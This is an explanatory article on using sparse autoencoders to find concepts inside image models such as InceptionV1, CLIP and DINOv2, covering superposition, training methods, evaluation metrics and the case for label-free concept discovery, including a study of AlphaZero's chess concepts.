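# Sparse autoencoders for finding the concepts inside image models without labels

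## Image models and the problem of reading their neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to find out what the larger one represents. It learns to rewrite that activity, a long list of numbers, as a few active items from a vocabulary of thousands, which it also learns during training. In image models, the method produces thousands of candidate concepts. Researchers disagree about whether these are the concepts the models actually use and whether there are better ways to find them. The dispute grew out of an earlier, simpler plan to read the models one neuron at a time.

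### Three kinds of image model

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images sorted into 1,000 classes, of which roughly a hundred are kinds of dog. Much of the early work on reading neurons used InceptionV1, an older Google classifier of this kind.

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, not a label, that other programs can use. Similar pictures get similar lists. OpenAI's encoder CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Its training task, explained in *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), is to predict which of the N × N possible pairings of N images and N captions are real. Training makes each image's list more similar to its own caption's list and less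 similar to those of other captions, so a user can afterwards sort pictures by writing down the candidate labels.

Meta's DINOv2 was trained on images alone, without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) first trained a model with a billion parameters, then distilled it into a series of smaller ones. Because the training used no words, any categories DINOv2 formed did not come from a list that a person wrote. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents its successor.

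An image generator works in the opposite direction, from text to picture. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using the user's prompt to guide each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the denoising takes place on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

### Activations, neurons and directions

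These models compute in layers, and each layer uses the numbers from the layer before to compute new ones. An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces for an image or for one region of it. Each position in the list is a neuron. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a layer applies the same neurons at every location in the picture, so a single neuron produces a map of values.

Most newer encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into squares and treats them as a language model treats words. With squares of 16 pixels, an image 224 pixels on a side gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each square gets an activation, called a patch token, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. Information passes between the tokens at every layer. An additional token, called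 CLS (short for "classification"), belongs to no square, and its final state represents the whole image.

An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where each neuron is one axis. A direction in this space is a mix of neurons in fixed proportions, such as 0.8 of one neuron and 0.6 of another. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight in the mix and adding the results gives how far the activation points along that direction. Each neuron's axis is also a direction, one that includes only that neuron.

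The axes are special only in some layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to layers where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a function treats the axes differently from all other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. In other layers, nothing distinguishes the axes. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the model would behave identically with completely different neurons. The main channel that carries information through a transformer is of this second kind, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

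### How researchers read a neuron

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. This is easy and often informative, but the top images may have several things in common, which makes it unclear which one the neuron responds to. For example, many of the top images for one InceptionV1 neuron were clocks, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) showed that the neuron responds to curves, such as the clocks' round rims.

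Researchers therefore also synthesise images. They start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that this procedure separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Without constraints, however, it produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. It also tends to show a single extreme case. For example, one synthesised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the researchers synthesised several images that differed from one another, all of them showed fur but only some showed eyes. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly included one of a spoon with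 the colour and texture of dog fur.

### Curves, cats and cars

In 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI used both techniques in a project called Circuits. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, and the journal Distill told prospective contributors that the plan was to go through them one by one.

The main example in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a family of ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curved lines at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Images synthesised to activate them show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves also activate them. Rotating a photograph makes one neuron stop responding and its neighbour start. The weights from the previous layer are arranged in a curve, later neurons for circles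 and spirals use the detectors as expected, and weights that the researchers set by hand reproduce much of the behaviour.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Strong activations matched his "curve" label well, but weak ones matched it less well. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's activity, and he and his colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This is good evidence for what the neuron mainly does, though it may also have a minor second role. The family of curve detectors also had gaps at certain angles, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found more detectors using sparse autoencoders.

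Nobody had trained InceptionV1 to detect curves, but a person might have guessed that it would. It also learned high-low frequency detectors, which no one would have put on a list of concepts beforehand. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps to mark the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues admit that the neurons confused them at first.

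Other neurons did not fit any single description. The most famous is neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these shared some subtle property and decided that they did not, because the synthesised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A 2026 rereading of the neuron disputes this. Units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and those that respond to only one are called monosemantic.

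Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network's wiring. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. The problem also occurs in newer models. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron from the last layer of a DINOv2 model whose top images have no evident connection. The mixtures can be fairly simple, however. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that most of the neurons that scored high on a measure of separability split into two or three groups of images. This result covers only neurons selected for splitting cleanly, so the others may have more complex mixtures.

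### More features than dimensions

Suppose that the meaningful units are directions and not neurons. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a property of the input that a model represents internally, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, distinguish a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version an activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum,

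*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature in the image at hand. On the weak version only some concepts behave like this.

The hypothesis is plausible because networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and the next layer can pick out a direction with just a weighted sum. Simple classifiers trained on activations, known as probes, can detect many concepts, which supports the weak version. The strong version has counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

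If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving features overlapping directions. A flat sheet of paper is enough to show how this works.

A layer with two neurons, one for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical, can represent three features, such as dog, car and violin, as arrows of length 1 from the centre. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. Any two have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5, so when only one feature is present, with strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero.

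| Present in the image | Activation (horizontal, vertical) | Readings for dog, car, violin | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.87, 0.50) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and car | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| dog, car and violin | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a single feature perfectly. When two are present, it recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel and it recovers none of them.

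The scheme therefore works well only when features are rare, or "sparse". If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, about 95% of the images that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the losses hardly matter. If each appears in half of all images, that share drops to 43% and the scheme works poorly. The drawing also shows how neurons like the cat-and-car one arise. The vertical neuron has a value of 0.5 for a dog alone and 0.5 for a car alone, although dogs and cars have separate directions.

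Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements by training tiny networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse and equally important, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Large layers have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the overlaps can be much smaller than 0.5. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much these toy results carry over to real networks.

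The best-known hint that a layer in a real image model can hold more features than it has dimensions again comes from InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, built from windows above and wheels below. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had a separate car feature before mixing it with dog features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it never distinguished dogs from cars. This still does not show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

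### Why mixed neurons do not prove superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a unit. Superposition is one explanation of it, and there are others.

Suppose we remove the violin from the sheet of paper and place dog at 45 degrees and car at 135 degrees. The two features are now perpendicular, so they don't crowd each other. Yet the vertical neuron's activation is 0.71 for both a dog and a car, and anyone looking at its top images would call it polysemantic. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation could do this for three features, because there are only two axes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

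An apparent mixture of concepts may also be a single concept unfamiliar to the observer, as was nearly the case with high-low frequency detectors. Or the model may store some information in a form other than a direction.

The same ambiguity affects evidence that directions are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) collected activations from an early layer of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, and grouped them by a standard clustering method without labels, which gave one direction per group. The top images for each direction resembled one another more than those for single neurons did, according to an automatic similarity score that agreed moderately well with human judgements in early layers. This is consistent with superposition, as Klindt and colleagues note,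 but the layer had 256 neurons and 128 directions scored about as well as 512, so the improvement does not depend on there being more features than dimensions.

The result does show that better units than neurons can exist in a layer and that a search without labels can find some of them. The search is difficult because a layer has infinitely many directions, and *Feature Visualization* had already reported that random ones often look interpretable, though less often than neurons do. A probe can find the direction for "dog", but only if somebody has thought of dogs and collected labelled examples. Nobody would have known to collect examples of a concept like the high-low frequency boundary. If neurons are not the units an image model uses to represent images, researchers need a way to find the right ones without a list of concepts to look for.

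## How a sparse autoencoder turns image activations into features

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions that represent features by assuming that features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one activation. If so, a good set of directions lets us rebuild every activation from just a few of them. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies with the input. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

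### An older idea

Researchers applied this idea to pictures before they applied it to networks. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 described photographs of natural scenes as sums of a few items from an "overcomplete" dictionary, one with more items than dimensions. The items that emerged were small, oriented edge filters, much like the cells that first process shape in the brain's visual cortex. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a large autoencoder, with about a billion connections, on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its neurons responded to cats' faces. That autoencoder was itself the image model, whereas today's are much shallower and are used to explain a model that somebody else has trained.

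This newer use became popular through work on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions from them. Work on image models has mostly borrowed its recipes from this language-model research, but images differ from text in ways that affect the settings.

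### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The procedure begins by running many images through the image model and storing the activations of one layer. The image model is frozen, so its own weights never change. The autoencoder then takes each activation *x* and computes two things:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

Take a layer with 768 numbers and a dictionary of 49,152 latents.

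- *x* is the activation, 768 numbers.
- *b* is a learned list of 768 numbers that typically starts near the average activation. Subtracting it leaves the latents to describe how this activation differs from an ordinary one.
- *W*_enc, the encoder, has one row of 768 weights per latent. Multiplying a row by *x* − *b* and adding up gives that latent's raw reading.
- *b*_enc holds one number per latent, which raises or lowers the reading.
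- σ is a function that sets most readings to zero.
- *z* is the result, 49,152 strengths, nearly all of them zero if training succeeds.
- *W*_dec, the decoder, has one column of 768 numbers per latent. These columns are the dictionary.
- *x̂* is the reconstruction, the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus *b*.

The expansion factor, here 64, is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions. An autoencoder of this size covers a single layer but has about 75 million weights, almost as many as the whole "Base" vision transformer.

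Training minimises a loss with two terms:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*z*)

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, summed over all 768 positions. *S*(*z*) is a penalty that grows as the latents become more active, and λ sets how much the penalty adds to the loss. The computer takes a batch of activations, often 4,096 at a time, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

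Training uses no labels, because the autoencoder's target for each activation is the activation itself. The images often come from ImageNet, but their class labels go unused. The choice of images still affects which features the autoencoder learns, since training provides little incentive to use a latent for something that rarely appears. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, for example, so an autoencoder trained on it is likely to learn features for them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained general autoencoders as well as some only on celebrity portraits and others only on pictures of birds, so that the specialised dictionaries would contain more features relevant to tasks involving those images.

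After training, a researcher can look at the images that activate a latent most strongly, just as they would for a neuron. A latent is something the autoencoder learned, and it may or may not match a feature that the image model represents.

### A worked example with three latents

The three arrows for dog, car and violin, 120 degrees apart on a sheet of paper, are enough to follow the calculation by hand. Suppose training has already found these directions, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, all biases are zero, and σ is the ReLU.

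| Present in the image | Activation *x* | Strengths *z* (dog, car, violin) | Reconstruction *x̂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| car at strength 2 | (−1.73, 1.00) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1.73, 1.00) |
| dog at 1 and car at 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| dog at 2 and car at 1 | (0.87, 1.50) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.30, 0.75) |

With the car alone, the readings are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. With dog and car together, both come out at half strength, as before, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. This interference also makes the reconstruction half as long as the activation. When the dog is twice as strong as the car, the car's reading is zero, so the car disappears from the description.

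The dictionary in this example is perfect, since it contains only the three true directions. The errors come from the encoder, and different encoder weights would not fix them. To measure the dog correctly whether or not a car or a violin is also present, the dog latent would need weights that give zero for both the car and the violin. But the dog direction is the negative of the other two added together, so those weights would also give zero for the dog.

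A slower method that tried out combinations of latents would find the answer "dog at 1, car at 1", but only by assuming sparsity. The three arrows cancel when added, so the strengths (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all produce the same activation, and the method would need to prefer few active latents to pick (1, 1, 0). In large dictionaries, an exact search of this kind is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly for speed, but also because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A network's next layer also processes its input with weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns what the model can use rather than what its activations contain. Some later designs, such as matching-pursuit autoencoders, do choose latents step by step.

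In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, but these small overlaps add up. If 32 latents with random directions are active at strength 1, the other 31 disturb each reading by roughly 0.2. With 1,400 active, the disturbance is about 1.4, which is more than the strength being read. This is why the number of active latents, known as L0, matters so much, although training can reduce the disturbance by adjusting the weights.

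### Four ways to keep most latents at zero

L0 itself is hard to use as the training penalty because it is a count, which jumps from one whole number to the next. A small change to a weight usually leaves the count the same, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Researchers have found four main ways around this. The table applies each to invented readings of four latents on two patches, one showing a dog and the other plain sky.

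| Method | Dog patch: 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 | Sky patch: 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty (readings end up 0.3 lower) | 2.7, 1.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** was the standard method in 2023. L1 is the sum of all latent strengths, which changes smoothly and so can guide training. But it penalises latents for being strong as well as for being numerous, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates every strength, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a single latent should have strength 2, training minimises (2 − *s*)² + λ*s*, and with λ = 0.2 the best value of *s* is 1.9. Halving all strengths and doubling the length of all decoder directions would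 also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed every direction's length at 1.

The value of λ can determine what the dictionary contains. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. An autoencoder split it mainly into one latent for each orientation, but also kept a third that responded to both. In two further autoencoders with a higher L1 penalty, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents stronger. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the double curve was a feature of the network.

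**TopK** drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest readings for each input. The researcher sets L0 directly, and there is no penalty to shrink the readings. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that on language models, TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU with L1 at the same L0. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits images badly because a patch of sky presumably contains fewer concepts than a patch with a face.

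**BatchTopK** removes that restriction. For a batch of *n* activations, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest readings, regardless of which activations they come from. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the number of active latents on a language model ranged from one to more than 80 per input. During training, a latent's strength on one image depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the autoencoder avoids this by using a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest readings kept in a number of batches. BatchTopK has become common in work on image models, for example in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which studies CLIP.

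**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. Readings below it become zero, and those above it pass unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage over the ordinary ReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. A latent often has a small positive reading even when its feature is absent. The ReLU lets these false alarms through, and lowering the bias to remove them also lowers the correct readings. A threshold removes the false alarms without changing the correct readings. The method uses L0 as its penalty. To handle the jumps at each threshold, it uses the readings very close to the threshold to estimate the effect of moving it. Its practical disadvantage is that one cannot choose L0 in advance and has to try different values of λ to see what L0 each produces.

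The differences between the newer methods are fairly small, and the choice of method seems to affect accuracy more than interpretability. In tests on language models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU. But when Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the larger of their two models, JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less at most sparsity levels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and a related design, and found them about equally interpretable.

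### Which activations to use

A language model has one activation per piece of text at each layer. Image models offer more choices, and each choice hides something.

A convolutional network produces a grid of activations for each image, one per position. In *The Missing Curve Detectors*, Liv Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet picture and trained on 5 billion activations in total, going through the data about 500 times. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This saves computation but gives less weight to whatever the network represents weakly. Latents trained this way show where in the picture something occurs. In early layers, each position depends on only a small region, so the latents describe curves and textures, not scenes.

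InceptionV1 presents another difficulty because its later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained on one branch per layer, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. When she later trained on a whole layer, up to 80% of some latents lay in the branch she had used, while others lay almost entirely outside it. A dictionary learned from one branch will therefore miss some features and capture only parts of others.

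In a vision transformer, the patch tokens serve as positions, so a researcher can map where a latent is active and more easily guess what it responds to. The map can mislead because a patch token in a late layer may carry information from distant parts of the image. Some transformers also reuse a few unimportant background patches for internal calculations, which gives those patches unusually large activations. Newer versions have spare tokens, called registers, for these calculations. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in DINOv2 that are active only on registers and follow properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary patches would not find these latents.

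Latents trained on the CLS token can show what an image contains but not where. In early layers, this token holds almost no information about the image. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes autoencoders with 24,576 latents trained on the CLS token after several of a vision transformer's twelve layers. After the fourth layer, only about 17 latents were ever active, and they reconstructed the token almost perfectly because it barely differed between images. In their work on steering, Joseph and colleagues found that CLIP's CLS token changes from sparse to rich around the middle layers.

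The last option is the final embedding, the encoder's output. In CLIP, it lies in the same space as the embeddings of captions, so one can compare a latent's direction with words. Some image generators also accept it as input, so one can edit it and look at the resulting picture. But it contains only what the encoder keeps through its last layer, so a curve detector that helped CLIP recognise a bicycle may not show up in it. The last layer is also not necessarily the easiest to interpret. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a release of eight autoencoders for different layers of a larger CLIP model, reports that layer 20 of 24 scored best on an automated test of monosemanticity, though it describes the analysis as preliminary.

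### What the numbers look like in practice

Researchers usually report L0 together with explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variation of the activations around their average. A score of 100% means perfect reconstruction, and 0% means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. They also report the share of dead latents, which never activate on the data.

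*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained autoencoders, gives the most complete figures for image models. Its autoencoders in the table below were trained with one pass through ImageNet, on a version of CLIP that cuts each picture into 49 squares. The two from *Sparse but Not Simpler* were trained with three passes through a data set of about the same size.

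| Autoencoder | Trained on | Latents | L0 | Explained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prisma*, ReLU | all tokens, last layer | 49,152 | 1,405 | 98% | under 0.1% |
| *Prisma*, ReLU | patch tokens, last layer | 49,152 | 829 | 99% | 44% |
| *Prisma*, TopK | CLS token, last layer | 49,152 | 64 | 84% | 2% |
| *Prisma*, TopK | CLS token, second layer | 49,152 | 64 | 96% | 95% |
| *Sparse but Not Simpler*, BatchTopK | all tokens, last layer | 24,576 | 128 | 95% | 37% |
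| *Sparse but Not Simpler*, BatchTopK | CLS token, last layer | 24,576 | 128 | 99% | 86% |

The L0 values in the first two rows are much higher than those for the language model GPT-2, whose autoencoders use between 12 and 74 active latents per token. Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: images may be denser than text, each of the 49 squares has to represent a large share of the picture, and training methods designed for language may not suit vision.

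A more basic problem is that an L0 of 1,405 exceeds the 768 dimensions of these activations. A set of 768 directions can reproduce any such activation exactly if none of them is redundant, so a description that uses more is not sparse in the sense the method requires. Gao and colleagues make the same point about language models, where reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. The autoencoders of Chiaburu and colleagues were even less sparse. Their ReLU versions activated about half of 12,288 latents on every patch, and their TopK versions activated a fifth, or roughly 2,450. We can therefore infer little about autoencoders that are actually sparse from evidence that such latents are hard to interpret.

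Much lower L0 values are possible. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* used 32 active latents out of 65,536, trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images. Fel and colleagues used only 8 active latents per token, out of 32,000, and still explained over 88% of the variance in DINOv2. Their design, called archetypal, also required every direction to be a mixture of real activations. In *Prisma*, one autoencoder for CLIP's patch tokens, trained with a much heavier L1 penalty than the others, used only 89 latents but explained just 72% of the variance. L0 thus depends largely on how much error researchers choose to accept, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a patch contains. Comparing L0 between patches within the same autoencoder is more informative. In CLIP, patches near the centre of a picture activate more latents than those at the edges, presumably because photographers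 centre their subjects.

Explained variance can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the patch tokens of a DINOv2 model without registers. The autoencoders explained 98.7% of the variance, but a single direction accounted for 96.2% of all variance in that layer. Outside that direction, they explained only about 66%. In models with registers, the dominant direction shrank to about 4% of the variance and the gap between the two figures almost vanished. The 88% that Fel and colleagues obtained on a model with registers may therefore be a better result than some figures of 98% or 99%. The autoencoders in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reached at most 81% on a small DINOv2, and the best result again came from the version with registers.

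Another check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction inside the running model and measure how much performance drops. In *Prisma*, the loss sometimes fell slightly instead. For the TopK autoencoder on CLIP's last CLS token, it went from 6.762 to 6.758. Joseph and colleagues think the reconstruction may remove noise. However, setting the activation to zero only raises the loss to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes, so the improvement is about 3% of the gap between the intact model and pure guessing. Gao and colleagues point out that scores using zeroed activations as their baseline tend to overstate an autoencoder's quality, because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

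### Dead latents

A latent is dead if its reading is never high enough to pass σ. It adds nothing to any reconstruction, and small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss, so training cannot revive it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of their latents died. Two changes reduced this to 7%, even in a dictionary of 16 million latents. They started each latent with encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and they added a term to the loss that trains dead latents to predict whatever part of the activation the other latents failed to reconstruct. This term usually involves the 512 most promising dead latents and is weighted 1/32 as much as the main error. Bricken and colleagues used a cruder remedy, periodically resetting dead latents to point at activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

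These remedies do not always help with images. In the table, *Prisma* and *Sparse but Not Simpler* both have many dead latents on CLS tokens from early layers, despite using countermeasures. This may be partly because each image supplies only one CLS token but at least 49 patch tokens, so there is much less CLS data to train on. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, switching from the CLS token to all tokens cut the share of dead latents at the last layer from 86% to 37%. Enlarging the dictionary on the CLS token from 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions barely changed the explained variance. In such cases, latents may be dead only because the dictionary is larger than the data require.

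But a dictionary with few dead latents, low L0 and high explained variance can still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents has a separate direction for every activation, so it can reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent. The loss would be close to ideal, but the dictionary would only be a list of activations. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder had found meaningful features, but did not find a satisfactory one.

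## The case for discovering concepts without labels

Training scores cannot show that a dictionary contains meaningful features. Many researchers pursue the method anyway, partly because they think the alternatives are bound to miss something. They rarely set this argument out in one place, but it has four premises:

1. A test built from labelled examples finds only the concepts its designer thought to look for.
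2. A very capable system may use concepts that people lack or would not guess.
3. Safety questions often ask whether a model contains anything unexpected, and only something close to a full inventory of its concepts could justify the answer "no".
4. Discovery without labels can grow with computing power, while human annotation cannot.

If all four are true, understanding very capable systems requires a method that finds concepts without labels.

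### What a labelled test can miss

In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals issued through the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah asked for methods that could discover algorithms nobody had anticipated, without prior assumptions about what a network computes. He gave CLIP as an example. Bias audits tend to focus on a few categories such as race and gender. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some for those categories, but also some for mental health, pregnancy and parental status.

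In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. One latent activated on text about software backdoors. It also activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Someone collecting labelled examples of software backdoors would have had no reason to include jewellery.

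A designer can also choose a concept that is close to the one a model represents but not the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a debate about a small network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that the network would represent whether a piece on a given square was black or white. It instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have required the initial assumption. However, researchers corrected the mistake without dictionary learning, by testing for a different concept.

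Labelled tests can also appear to find a concept that a layer does not yet detect. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not dog heads. A probe could combine these features to identify dog heads, making it look as if the layer already had a dog-head detector.

The premise is close to true by definition. How much it matters depends on how often people's guesses about a model are wrong.

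### Concepts people lack or would not guess

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and people often represent the world differently. Some image models recognise elephants by the texture of their skin more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These examples show that people may fail to guess what a model uses, but not that models have concepts people lack, since anyone can understand the finger cue once someone points it out.

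Sharkey and colleagues argue that if a system outperforms every tool people have designed, it probably represents something unknown to us. They point to tasks such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do at all. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that a machine can also be superhuman through sheer computing power, or by reasoning in new ways about things people already know.

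The study by Schut and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a superhuman system has concepts unfamiliar to people. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts absent from human play.

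They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favoured concepts that the program had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that its search had rejected, and looked for a direction *v* that separated them:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

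Here *z*⁺ is the network's activation at one step of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ is its activation at the same step of a rejected one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, tends to produce directions that involve few neurons.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the AlphaZero method solves a separate problem for each concept and produces no dictionary. It also makes the direction itself sparse, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many latents are active at once. It needs no human labels, but it relies on AlphaZero's own evaluation of which continuation is better, and an image encoder provides no such signal.

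Schut and colleagues kept only the directions that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reconstruct them better than activations from grandmasters' games did. Fewer than 2% of the directions passed both filters. The second filter measures whether a concept appears in human games, which is not quite the same as whether any human knows it.

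Finally, they tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
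| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

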